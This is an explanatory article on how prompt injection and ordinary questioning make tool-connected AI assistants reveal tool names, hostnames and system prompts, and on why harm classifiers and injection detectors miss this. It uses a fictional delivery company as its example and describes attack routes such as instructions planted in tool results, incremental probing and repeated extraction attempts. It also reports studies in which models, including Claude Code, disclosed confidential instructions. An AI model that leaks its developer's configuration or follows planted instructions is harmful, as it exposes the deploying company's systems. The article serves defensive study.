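# How prompt injection exposes the system architecture of AI assistants, and why content filters miss it

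## What a tool-connected assistant holds about its own architecture

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker supplies text that makes a large language model act against the instructions of the developer whose software uses it. The model's reply may then reveal details of the software's architecture, including the tools it can operate, the inputs those tools take, the outside services it connects to and, in some cases, the name of a server inside a company's network. A harm classifier, a model that scores text against fixed categories of harmful content such as hate or violence, has no category for these details.

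Disclosure is possible because the model needs some of this information for the assistant to work. Early chatbots only answered questions, but current assistants also use tools, which are functions in other software, to look up orders, change bookings and edit files. As Weber (2026) describes in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, a language model can only produce text, so it uses a tool by writing a request that the surrounding program carries out. The model therefore needs a description of what it may request and in what form.

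### One request, from question to reply

Larkway Parcels is a fictional delivery company with a support assistant on its website. The assistant has three tools: `track_parcel` reports where a parcel is, `reschedule_delivery` moves a delivery to another day, and `open_claim` files a claim for a lost or damaged parcel. A customer writes that her parcel has not arrived and asks whether she can have it on Friday.

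The company's software first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces a reply. The context includes the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions on tone, refund policy and subjects to decline. It also includes a tool schema for each tool, which is a machine-readable description of the tool's name, purpose and parameters (the inputs a call can supply). The customer's message follows.

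The model's first output is a tool call, a short structured text containing the name `track_parcel` and the tracking number from the customer's message. This text has no effect until the runtime acts on it. The runtime is the ordinary software around the model that executes tool calls and holds credentials. It matches the name to a function, adds the key for the tracking service and sends the request to the service's endpoint, the network address where it accepts requests. The service returns a result showing that the parcel is at the Leeds depot and due out on Thursday. The runtime adds this to the context as a tool result and runs the model again on the longer text. The second output is a call to `reschedule_delivery` with the depot's code from the earlier result. The runtime executes this call too, and the model's third output is a sentence confirming Friday to the customer. She sees that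 sentence, but not the schemas, calls or results.

Commercial systems follow the same loop. In Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for Claude developers, each new request contains the original messages, the model's response and the tool result, and the loop repeats until the model returns something other than a tool call. In the five-step flow that OpenAI's *Function calling* describes, the request that carries the tool's output includes the tool definitions again. Developers have to resend them because a language model keeps nothing between requests. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) documents this in Ark, a 1,471-line coding agent written for research and teaching. Before every request, Ark rebuilds its context from the system prompt (which lists the tools), the task, the project's own instructions, a summary of the work so far and the four most recent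 steps. In a system of this design, the tool list is present at every turn, including turns that don't need a tool.

Assistants with very many tools can hold only part of the full tool list in context at any moment. OpenAI lets developers defer rarely used tools, so that the model searches for them and loads them on demand, and it suggests making fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn.

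### What the model needs and what the runtime can keep

The model needs a tool's name and parameter names to write a valid call, and without a description it has little basis for choosing one tool over another. It does not need to know how the tool works inside. Anthropic says that for tools developers write themselves, Claude receives the schema and the returned result, but never the implementation. Weber places the function code, service endpoints and credentials on the runtime's side. Valente writes that in Ark, even the model provider's address is a configuration setting, in the module that communicates with the provider.

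Developers can shift this boundary. OpenAI advises them not to make the model fill in a value that the program already has. If the program has the order number from an earlier menu, the refund tool should take no parameters and the code should supply the number. The advice is meant to improve reliability, but following it also keeps a parameter name out of the model's context.

Much of the other advice on tool design conflicts with this. The same guide proposes an "intern test", in which the developer asks whether a person could use the function correctly with only the text the model gets, then adds the answers to that person's questions to the prompt. Anthropic's *Define tools* recommends detailed descriptions, and tool names that begin with the service, such as GitHub or Slack, because the prefix removes ambiguity as the number of tools grows. These reasons are sensible, but an outsider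 who manages to read the names and descriptions can also learn which services the assistant is connected to and how its tools are used.

### Tools that outside services describe

Many assistants use tools that their developers did not write. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard by which outside services describe their tools to an assistant. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). In July 2026, its maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of their main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

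A service that offers tools through MCP runs a server that returns a list of its tools in response to a standard request. Each entry has a name, a description and an input schema, and may also have a display title, icons, an output schema and notes on the tool's behaviour. The service writes this text, so the assistant's developer may never have read it closely. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's chapter on tools, includes a sample entry for a tool that runs database queries on Google Cloud Spanner and takes a region as a parameter. Even this ordinary description reveals the database product and the cloud provider.

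Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) separates servers from the host, the application that contains the assistant. The host runs one client for each server, and the host and clients are part of the runtime. A server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the full history stays with the host. This keeps one service from learning about another, except through whatever the model writes into the arguments of a call. But the host gathers material from all the servers into a single context, which can list many of a company's integrations side by side.

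The July 2026 version also moved some information into the context. Earlier versions had a session identifier in the network traffic, outside the model's input, that let a server connect one request with the next. Now a server that has to remember something, such as an open shopping basket, returns an identifier, or handle, and the model copies it into later calls. Model Context Protocol recommends this over hidden session state because the model can pass the handle from one tool to another. The specification also recommends opaque handles, since encoding internal structure in a handle encourages parsing or guessing. A Larkway claim number that spelled out the depot and the database server, instead of being a random string, would add another architecture detail to the context.

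### Eight details in the parcel assistant's context

Endpoints and credentials enter the context when a developer writes them there or a tool returns them. Error messages can easily contain them. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. These errors include failures of the underlying service, so a raw database error can reach the model the same way as a note that a delivery date must be in the future. The specification requires servers to sanitise their outputs, but whoever writes the server has to implement this.

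At Larkway, details have entered by both routes. A developer wrote the name of the environment (the running copy of the system, such as live or test) into the system prompt to help staff tell live conversations from tests. A colleague mentioned in the description of `open_claim` that claims go to a PostgreSQL database. Then the customer, having booked Friday, tries to claim for an earlier parcel that arrived broken. The claims database does not respond in time, and the tool returns the full error message with the server's hostname in it, so the context now holds eight architecture details.

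| Kind of detail | In the context | How it got there | What only the runtime holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `track_parcel` | Tool schema | The function's code and the endpoint of the tracking service |
| Tool name | `reschedule_delivery` | Tool schema | The endpoint of the route-planning service and the key for it |
| Tool name | `open_claim` | Tool schema | The username and password for the claims database |
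| Parameter name | `tracking_number` | Schema of `track_parcel` | The customer's account number, which the code adds to each call |
| Parameter name | `depot_code` | Schema of `reschedule_delivery` | The list of depots against which the code checks the value |
| Environment name | `prod-eu` | A line in the system prompt | The access keys for that environment |
| Internal hostname | `claims-db-02.larkway.internal` | An error message from `open_claim` | The network rules that decide which machines may connect |
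| Database type | PostgreSQL | The description of `open_claim` | The table structure and the text of the queries |

The assistant would fail without the three tool names and the two parameter names, but it does not need the environment name, the hostname or the database type. The developers could have left two of these out, and a plain notice that claims were unavailable would have served the customer as well as the raw error did. The hostname entered the context only when the claim failed, so what a context contains depends on the conversation as well as on how a developer set up the system.

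The entries in the right-hand column are not in the model's context, so no question can make the model copy them into a reply. It can only guess at them unless a tool returns them or a developer pastes them into a prompt.

### Why instructions and data share one stream

A language model receives its input as one sequence of text. When a developer supplies tools, Anthropic's API builds the start of that sequence from a template that Anthropic publishes. The template begins with a statement that tools are available, followed by formatting instructions, the tool definitions, the developer's system prompt and the tool configuration. OpenAI also puts function definitions into the system message, in a syntax it trained its models on, and bills developers for them as input. The conversation and the tool results go into the same sequence. If Larkway's developer adds a rule against discussing internal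 systems, that rule is in the same text as the list of those systems.

Older software can keep commands and data apart. When a website looks up a customer's name in a database, the program can send the query and the name separately, and the database will then treat the name as a value whatever words it contains. A language model receives commands and data in one sequence. Providers label the parts of that sequence and train their models to give the developer's part more weight. This helps, but the labels are also part of the sequence, and the preference is a learned tendency that can fail. An instruction in a customer's message, or in a note attached to a parcel, reaches the model in the same form as the developer's rule, as words that may or may not affect what it writes next.

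The runtime's checks are ordinary program code, so it can refuse a call to `open_claim` for a parcel that belongs to someone else, no matter how persuasive the text that led the model to write it. No equally firm check controls which words from its context the model repeats in a reply.

### Direct and indirect injection

Simon Willison, a programmer, popularised the name "prompt injection" in September 2022. Two months later, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) gave an early systematic account of it in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They found that simple handwritten inputs could divert GPT-3, then the most widely deployed language model in production, from its task. They stressed that a malicious attacker needed little skill to do this. They examined goal hijacking, in which the model pursues the attacker's goal instead of the application's, and prompt leaking, in which it prints some or all of the application's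 instructions.

In direct prompt injection, the user types input that makes the model act against the developer's instructions. Prompt leaking was an early form of the disclosures that now concern tool-connected assistants. In 2022 it targeted an application's written instructions. Providers now place tool definitions beside those instructions, so the same kind of attack can also expose schemas.

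*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) showed that an attacker can inject prompts into an assistant without being its user. Applications had begun to add web pages, documents and emails to the context, so an attacker could plant instructions in such content and wait for somebody else's assistant to read it. The paper demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. In one case, the Bing Chat sidebar in the Edge browser responded to instructions on a web page that were hidden from human visitors. The paper compared processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code, because text from a stranger could steer the program.

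They called the attack indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions placed in content the model reads, such as a web page, an email, a tool description or a tool result. Later that year, *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) divided the literature into "direct" attacks, including Perez and Ribeiro's work, and "indirect" attacks, which covered the newer scenarios. The success rates from the early demonstrations are out of date because providers have long since replaced the models involved. Both routes still exist, because assistants still read what users type and what tools return.

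Both routes exist at Larkway. A customer can attempt direct injection by writing a message designed to make the assistant recite its tool list. A sender can attempt indirect injection by putting instructions into a parcel's delivery note, which `track_parcel` returns and the runtime places in the context of whichever customer asks about that parcel. The sender cannot read the assistant's reply, so an indirect attack that aims to collect information needs a way to send it back. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that the model's own tools can provide one.

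### User data, training data and model weights

Architecture details are easy to confuse with user data, which can also leak from an AI system. User data is information about the people the system serves, such as the Larkway customer's address or claims history, so a leak exposes them. A leaked tool name instead reveals something about the company's software. User data can be in the same context as the tool schemas, and one injection can target both. The information thefts that Greshake and colleagues warned about mostly involved user data: credentials, personal details and chat sessions.

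A password or access key lets whoever holds it into a system, while a hostname or parameter name only describes one. A credential in the context is therefore a more serious mistake than any of the eight entries in the table, even if it arrived by the same route.

Training data is the text a model learned from before deployment. A model can sometimes reproduce passages of it, even without tools or a system prompt. Larkway's private tool names would normally be absent from that text, but the model can write them correctly because the runtime supplies them with each request. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. They are not text in the context, so a reply that listed every tool and schema would contain none of them.

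Tool names can come from training as well as from context for some standard tools. Anthropic publishes fixed schemas for a few common operations, such as running shell commands and editing files, and has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with those schemas. Claude could therefore name one of these tools in a deployment that does not have it, so a plausible tool name in a reply does not by itself show that the name was in the context.

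## Why harm and toxicity filters do not react

Larkway could screen its assistant's messages with a harm classifier, a separate model that runs alongside the assistant. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google all offer one.

### How a harm classifier scores a message

When a customer writes to the assistant, the runtime first sends the text to the classifier. The classifier scores the text for each category of harmful content, and the runtime blocks the message if any score passes its threshold. Otherwise the message goes on to the assistant's model. The runtime can put the model's reply through the same steps before the customer sees it. A toxicity filter works the same way, with categories limited to abusive language.

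The free classifier in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories, plus one overall flag. Microsoft grades text at four severity levels, from safe to high, and the customer chooses the level at which blocking starts. Llama Guard 4, documented in Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, is a language model that outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the text is unsafe, the codes of the categories it violates. Developers can also get a numeric score for "unsafe" from the probability of the first token (the first unit of text that the model produces), a method that Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes for the previous version.

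Suppose a customer asks the Larkway assistant which other systems it is connected to. The message might score 0.02 for illicit advice and less than 0.01 in every other category (illustrative scores), so it would pass a filter with a threshold of 0.5 in each category. The reply, which mentions `open_claim` and a PostgreSQL database, would also pass.

The classifier correctly gave both texts low scores, because neither contains hate, violence or advice on committing a crime. It was not designed to detect prompt injection. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 would block this question, but only by accident, and it would also block many other harmless messages that score as high.

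### The categories of four current filters

None of the filters' published category lists covers architecture details. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a service that screens prompts and responses with several filters, and the table includes only the service's harm categories.

| Filter | Harm categories | Nearest to an environment name |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, elections, code interpreter abuse | Privacy, intellectual property, cyber crime (part of non-violent crimes) |
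| Omni-moderation (OpenAI) | Harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence, subdivided into 13 | Illicit advice |
| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | Hate and fairness, sexual content, violence, self-harm | None |
| Model Armor (Google Cloud) | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content, dangerous content, child sexual abuse material | Dangerous content |

Meta's privacy category, one of the nearest, does not cover Larkway's environment name, `prod-eu`. Meta defines privacy as nonpublic personal information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security, and `prod-eu` identifies no person. Neither does the database server's hostname, although it has some bearing on the company's security.

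Meta's intellectual property category covers replies that may violate a third party's rights. A short label like `prod-eu` is hardly a protected work, and it belongs to Larkway anyway. A complete tool description written by an outside service comes closer to fitting the category, because the text belongs to someone else. But the classifier would have to recognise whose text it was, and Meta warns that judgments about intellectual property may need factual, up-to-date knowledge.

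Cyberattack categories concern help with an attack. Llama Guard's cyber crime entry covers replies that enable, encourage or endorse hacking, while its code interpreter category covers abuses such as breaking out of the isolated environment where code runs. OpenAI's illicit category requires advice or instructions for committing an illicit act. A request for help breaking into `claims-db-02.larkway.internal` could well score high on these, but a question asking for the claims server's name, or a reply that gives only the name, contains nothing these categories cover.

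Microsoft also lists a task adherence check alongside its four harm categories. It detects tool calls and replies that do not match the user's request. If a user asks for a list of tools and receives one, the reply matches the request.

Most of these categories describe text that would be harmful on any company's website. Whether `prod-eu` is sensitive depends on facts about Larkway that are not in the text the classifier scores. Similarly, PostgreSQL is a publicly documented product, and its name becomes an architecture detail only when a reply connects it with Larkway's claims.

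*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several harm classifiers on NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that contain words typical of injection attempts, so any flag was an error. ShieldGemma flagged none. On prompts with three such words, WildGuard flagged 2.65%, Qwen3Guard 3.54% and Granite 10.62%. The results are indirect evidence that mentioning instructions and systems usually doesn't change a harm classifier's verdict, though Granite is a partial exception.

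Developers can add their own categories. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains how to rewrite the category descriptions that Llama Guard receives, and Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists a preview service for training custom ones. Larkway could define a category for replies that reveal internal systems. It would then have to find out whether the classifier can distinguish between "I can open a claim for you", which customers need to hear, and a reply that names the function and the database behind it.

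### Injection detectors and sensitive-data matching

Injection detectors are classifiers trained to recognise attempts to override a model's instructions. Microsoft's version, Prompt Shields, checks user messages for attempts to change the system's rules, for example by giving the model a persona with no rules. It also checks documents and tool results for planted commands, including commands to access or steal data. Microsoft classes a message as "no prompt attack" when it fits the system's intended use and doesn't try to get around the rules. A polite question about Larkway's integrations could easily meet that description.

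Sensitive-data matching searches text for particular kinds of data, regardless of the writer's intent. In its basic mode, Google Cloud's Model Armor checks for credit card numbers, financial account numbers, two kinds of US identification number, Google Cloud credentials and Google Cloud API keys. If a developer had pasted one of those keys into Larkway's system prompt and the model repeated it, this check could stop the reply. The basic mode doesn't check for tool names or hostnames, but customers can define more detailed rules in an advanced mode. Larkway could add a rule there for hostnames ending in `.larkway.internal`.

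A customer's threat against depot staff should trigger the harm classifier, an order to disregard the developer's instructions should trigger the injection detector, and a card number in a reply should trigger the data matching. But a customer could ask which systems the assistant uses and receive the environment name `prod-eu` in the answer without triggering any of the three, even if all of them are running. Microsoft lists harm, prompt attacks, protected material and personal information as separate risks in one product, and a company using it can switch on the checks for all four and still have no check for an environment name.

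Some detectors have begun to cover disclosure directly. In November 2025, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* (2025) announced prompt leakage detection for Amazon's filtering service. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines prompt leakage as user prompts designed to extract the system prompt, developer instructions or other confidential configuration details. Detection is available only in the Standard tier, and the filter evaluates only text that the developer has tagged as user input. AWS requires the tags because a developer's own instructions can closely resemble an attack. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier with a similar category, "system prompt exfiltration", which includes attempts to extract a model's internal configuration.

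These categories come much closer to covering `prod-eu` than privacy or cyber crime does. But they still depend on recognising an attempt to extract something, which is hard to do from a single question.

### Ordinary questions that resemble probes

People have good reasons to ask an assistant what it can do. A Larkway customer may want to know whether it can see claims as well as deliveries. The owner of an online shop may ask whether Larkway's systems connect to the software that prints her labels, and will probably choose another carrier if she gets no answer. Someone mapping the company's systems can ask the same questions in the same words, and a text classifier has no access to what the sender intends to do with the answer.

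Training can make the overlap worse. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, includes a simple baseline that gives each word in a message a weight and adds the weights up, with large positive weights moving the verdict towards injection. Among the security-related words it lists, "tool" has the highest weight at 5.88, followed by "internal" at 5.83. "Disregard", a more obvious sign of an injection attempt, has 5.18, and "system" has 5.11. A shop owner who asks about an internal tool or a booking system therefore uses words that this baseline strongly associates with attacks. Neural detectors also use word order and context, so these weights don't apply to them directly, but they too learn from training data in which such words may appear mostly in attacks.

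Vendors leave the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms to the customer. Google Cloud lets developers choose how confident Model Armor must be before it reports an injection. The lowest threshold flags text with even a slight indication of a violation and carries a high risk of false alarms, so Google advises starting with a higher one. For applications like Gemini Enterprise, its workplace assistant, it recommends the highest threshold. Such a setting lets through messages like an ambiguous question about integrations.

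### What rare probes do to an accurate detector

Suppose Larkway's assistant receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are probes for architecture details. A detector that catches 95% of probes and falsely flags 1% of harmless messages would flag 95 probes and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages. Of the 10,094 alerts, 95 would be correct, or about 0.9%.

The share of alerts that are right is the detector's precision. If p is the share of messages that are probes, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

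precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Raising the detection rate hardly improves precision when p is this small. A detector that caught all 100 probes, with the same false-alarm rate, would have a precision of 1.0%. For half the alerts to be correct at a 95% detection rate, Larkway would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.0095%, or one false alarm per 10,500 harmless messages.

If the runtime blocks every flagged message, it blocks about 105 harmless messages for each probe it stops. If it instead sends the alerts to a staff member who spends one minute on each, reading them takes 168 hours. The share of correct alerts depends heavily on the assumed number of probes. On a service where one message in 100 was a probe, about half of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

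The same effect appears in published results. *PIDS-Bench* calculated precision for two detectors at different mixes of harmless and injected text. The better detector's precision was 0.893 with nine harmless messages to each injection, 0.431 at 99 to one and 0.070 at 999 to one. The other's fell to 0.038 at 999 to one. Extending the better detector's figures to Larkway's mix, 9,999 to one, gives a precision of roughly 0.007. So a reported precision near 0.9 can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how a detector will perform on a public website.

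### Measured error rates of injection detectors

The example assumes a fixed false-alarm rate of 1%, but measured rates vary widely with the test text. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), Meta's injection detector Prompt Guard flagged 0.6% of the harmless prompts. Two harm classifiers, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation model, flagged 0.1% and 2.2%. In Meta's own English test, Llama Guard 4 had a false-alarm rate of 11% and caught 69% of harmful replies.

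In *PromptShield* (2025), the first Prompt Guard caught only 22.8% of injections at its standard threshold, with false alarms on 2.9% of harmless text. Raising the threshold until false alarms fell to about 1% reduced detection to 12.8%. *PromptShield* argued that such low false-alarm rates are the ones that matter in practice, for much the same reason as in the Larkway calculation.

Newer detectors are better, though unevenly. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) evaluated fifteen of them on the text that tools return to an assistant. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two simulated benchmarks, AgentDojo (office, travel and banking tasks) and τ-bench (retail and airline customer service), without running a language model. This gave outputs known to be harmless. Liu then planted published attack instructions in the data, replayed the calls and labelled as injected every output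 that changed. A third benchmark, BIPIA, contains injections in emails, tables and answers about code.

The table shows five of the detectors. To compare detection fairly, Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless text in that benchmark. The false alarm figures use the standard threshold instead.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
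|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

The worst detector in the study, JasperLS, flagged 93.1% of the harmless τ-bench outputs. One false alarm can stop a whole task, so even a moderate false-alarm rate can block many tasks that need several tool calls. ProtectAI v2 would have blocked 80.3% of the customer-service tasks. PIGuard gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a plain message confirming that a password had changed.

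PIGuard scored 95.1% on BIPIA because its training data contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs, although none with the attack strings used in the main test. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on text shaped like tool output, led on both agent benchmarks, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and those benchmarks. False alarm rates on ordinary prose, such as ProtectAI v2's 0.5% on web pages, did not predict false alarm rates on tool output. To learn how often a detector will interrupt its customers, Larkway has to test it on what `track_parcel` and its other tools actually return.

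Liu regards the detection figures as upper bounds, because the attacks were fixed and an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would evade it more often. Apart from PIGuard, no detector or other method in the comparison caught more than 39% of injections that ask for an unrelated, harmless task. A planted instruction to describe the assistant's tools is probably more like these injections than like an order to transfer money, so detection rates for harmful actions may overstate how often a detector would catch it.

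System prompt extraction resembles the disclosure of architecture details even more closely. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, mixed extraction attempts into ordinary user messages. Prompt Guard 2 caught 94% to 97% of the attempts from one published collection. It caught only about 35% of those produced by LeakAgent, a program trained to generate them, while another detector, LLM Guard, caught about 71% of the LeakAgent attempts. Across all the mixtures, Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged 3% to 13% of harmless messages. The 95% detection rate in the Larkway example is realistic for some attempts but too high for others, and its 1% false-alarm rate is lower than Prompt Guard 2's in any of these tests.

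### Patterns that a single message does not show

Many filters score each message separately. Google Cloud states that Model Armor inspects each prompt and response independently and keeps no conversation history. *GLiGuard* reports errors on prompts that are harmless in isolation and harmful only in the context of the conversation, which the classifier does not receive. Someone who wants to map Larkway's systems can ask for one detail at a time, so the only evidence may be that they keep asking.

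Counting alerts over a conversation could help with the base-rate problem too. Suppose a detector has a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors on different messages are independent. The chance of three or more false alarms in a harmless conversation of ten messages is about one in 8,800. If someone sends ten probes and the detector has only a 50% chance of catching each one, it will still raise three or more alerts about 95% of the time. In practice, however, the errors are probably not independent. The shop owner who asks one question about integrations is likely to ask several, and the detector may flag them all for the same reason.

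*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) shows why averaging message scores fails. If every message in a conversation scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 whether there are two messages or twenty, so a filter with a threshold of 0.7 never reacts. Corll instead takes the highest score for any single message and adds 0.45 multiplied by the share of messages that match a suspicious pattern, plus further amounts for matches in several categories, rising scores or repeated requests. Four messages that each score 0.5 and match a suspicious pattern give 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, and the filter blocks the conversation. Three clean messages followed by one that scores 0.3 give 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.45, or about 0.41, and the conversation passes.

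Corll tested the formula on 10,654 conversations. It caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.20%), including legitimate discussions of what AI systems can do. Of the conversations it flagged, 81.5% were attacks, but attacks made up 5.5% of the test. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, this precision would drop below 1%, as it did for single messages.

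The attack conversations were also artificial, assembled from sentences with recognisable injection phrases. On two other datasets, in which each message used harmless language, the formula caught nothing, because it only adds up the scores of individual messages. A series of polite questions about Larkway's integrations might match no pattern, and the total would then stay at zero however long the series was.

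Another approach is to give the detector the whole conversation as one input. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) tested this on 2,400 conversations with a detector called BAGEL. BAGEL reached an F1 score of 0.704, a measure that combines precision and detection rate into one number between 0 and 1. It had not been trained on conversations and could accept only 512 tokens at a time, so the test truncated longer conversations.

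Nayan and colleagues built AdvGuard, a system that compares a user's messages with one another. It links each new message to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough, so repeated attempts to extract the same text form a growing cluster. A statistical test picks out unusually large, tightly connected clusters, and a small neural network classifies them as attacks or ordinary conversation. The researchers mixed extraction attempts into three sets of real or simulated conversations. Scoring each message separately caught 69% of the attempts, while the full system caught all of them. On WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the full system also reduced false alarms from 18.3% to 3.2%.

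These results concern extraction attempts that resemble one another, which is what AdvGuard measures. Questions about a carrier's booking tools, its claims database and its server regions may be too different to form a cluster. AdvGuard also needs about 30 related messages before it analyses a cluster, and until then it relies on its single-message detector. A Larkway customer who learned the names of three tools in six messages would finish long before cluster analysis began.

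## Disclosure through ordinary conversation

If a customer's question passes the filters, what Larkway's assistant reveals depends mainly on how the provider trained the model and what the developer wrote in the system prompt.

### Why a model describes its own context

Providers train models to be helpful, and a helpful reply uses whatever relevant information the context contains. If a customer asks why her claim failed, the assistant can give a better explanation if it uses the error message. Confidentiality conflicts with helpfulness when the model must leave out information that would improve the reply. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this conflict as one of two reasons why models disclose their system prompts.

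The other reason is uneven refusal training. A model learns to refuse from examples, which can't cover every form a request might take. It may refuse when a user asks outright for its instructions, yet reproduce them when asked to do what looks like routine work on a piece of text. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) found that models can leak protected instructions this way even when the request doesn't try to override them. The models treated the request as a legitimate task and completed it. Some replies leaked only part of the prompt.

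A confidentiality rule is only text in the context, so the model has to judge whether a given message falls under it. Larkway's rule against discussing internal systems would probably cover a question about `open_claim`. It less clearly covers an explanation of why a claim failed, which the customer has good reason to want.

### How small answers add up

Suppose the owner of an online shop uses the Larkway assistant several times in a week. On Monday it tells her that it can track parcels, move deliveries and open claims. On Tuesday it explains that it can't move one of her deliveries without a depot code. On Thursday a claim fails, and it apologises that the claims database did not respond and says the fault affects only the European system. A considerate employee might have told her any of this, but by the end of the week she knows of three functions, one required parameter, a separate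 claims database and a regional deployment.

Repeating a question also makes disclosure more likely, because a model's replies vary. If the claims server's hostname is in the context and a confidentiality rule fails to protect it in 5% of attempts, the chance that twenty independent attempts reveal it at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, measured how much a long series of questions can recover, although they targeted the records behind a tool rather than the assistant's architecture. They gave an assistant ten tools, one of which searched a collection of 200 records, such as medical consultations or marketing emails. A program sent the assistant 200 questions, worded as requests for help with tasks, and received only the final replies. It used names and facts from those replies to write later questions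 aimed at records it had not yet recovered.

Across six collections, the program recovered an average of 74.3% of the records when it had rough descriptions of the assistant's other tools, and 66.3% when it did not. An instruction in the system prompt to reject extraction attempts reduced recovery for the medical collection from 82% to 58%. A detector that judged the intent of each question also reduced recovery but did not stop it, because the aim of extracting records was apparent only from the whole series of questions.

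Each question looked ordinary, but real users would not ask such a series. Using 200 expert-level questions from a public question set recovered 41% of the records in the same medical collection, and using 1,000 such questions recovered 53%. Normal use therefore exposes a fair amount of a small collection, but much less than questions chosen to cover it.

### Records and architecture

The program knew from the start what the target tool did. It obtained the tool's content but did not learn its name or parameters. The equivalent at Larkway would be copying the company's entire guide to prohibited goods by asking about one item after another. The assistant's purpose is to share that guide, so the developer can't forbid it to answer. The assistant can withhold tool names and hostnames without any loss to customers.

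The amount of information to extract differs too. With the number of questions fixed at 200, coverage began to fall when Zang and colleagues enlarged a collection to 700 records. Larkway's context holds only eight architecture details. A cap on questions per customer would slow the copying of a large collection, but someone could map the assistant's tools long before reaching it.

Permissions limit this kind of copying, since the program obtained only records the assistant was allowed to show that user. A hostname in an error message has no such permission attached. Knowing the architecture can also help someone copy content. In the study, descriptions of the other tools raised recovery by eight percentage points.

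### Asking 41 models for their instructions

Zheng and colleagues built a coding agent that questions another model to try to recover its system prompt. The agent chooses among 28 hand-designed approaches and learns as it goes which ones work on that model. In January 2026 they ran it on 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many providers through one programming interface. The agent had up to 20 attempts at each model.

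Disclosure took an average of 4.8 turns for the 12 closed-weight models, which are available only through an interface someone else runs. It took 2.4 turns for the 23 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and 1.3 for the six fine-tunes, which are existing models that other developers have trained further. A single request was enough for 33 of the 41 models. The other eight, mostly from OpenAI's GPT family, required a longer exchange.

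The paper reports 100% success. It defines success as a consistency score of at least 0.7, which means a model's descriptions of its instructions resembled one another across several attempts. With a threshold of 0.85, the success rate drops to 46.3%.

The researchers' own grading of the content also shows less disclosure than the headline suggests. They graded 2% of the results (one model out of 41) as verbatim and 29% as strong, with detailed structure and specific rules. The remaining 68% were weak, containing little more than the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm. A weak result reveals almost nothing about which tools an assistant has.

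### Whether there was a prompt to recover

Many of the 41 models may have had no hidden prompt. A developer who calls a model directly through an API normally supplies the system prompt. If the developer sends none, the context contains no standing instructions except any that the provider or an intermediary adds. The model can still answer questions about its instructions by describing principles it learned in training, and its answers may well be consistent.

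Some of the models were probably repeating things from their training data. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one, although a provider that wrote a hidden prompt would probably have put the correct name in it. One model, StepFun's Step3, named three different developers depending on how the agent asked.

Only xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast returned actual prompt text, including its markup. Its answer had a similarity of 0.89 to a prompt that xAI had published. (The researchers convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compare the lists; identical texts score 1.) This is good evidence that the text was genuine, but because the prompt was public, Grok could have learned it in training instead of copying it from its context.

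Finished products are a better test, because their developers do write instructions for them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, disclosed its system prompt when the researchers asked for it directly. It then helped them obtain the prompts of its subagents, the specialised agents that handle parts of a task. These prompts contained real architecture details, such as which subagents exist and that the one for exploring files may not change them. The recovered prompt for that subagent had a similarity of 0.94 to one that others had extracted from the installed software.

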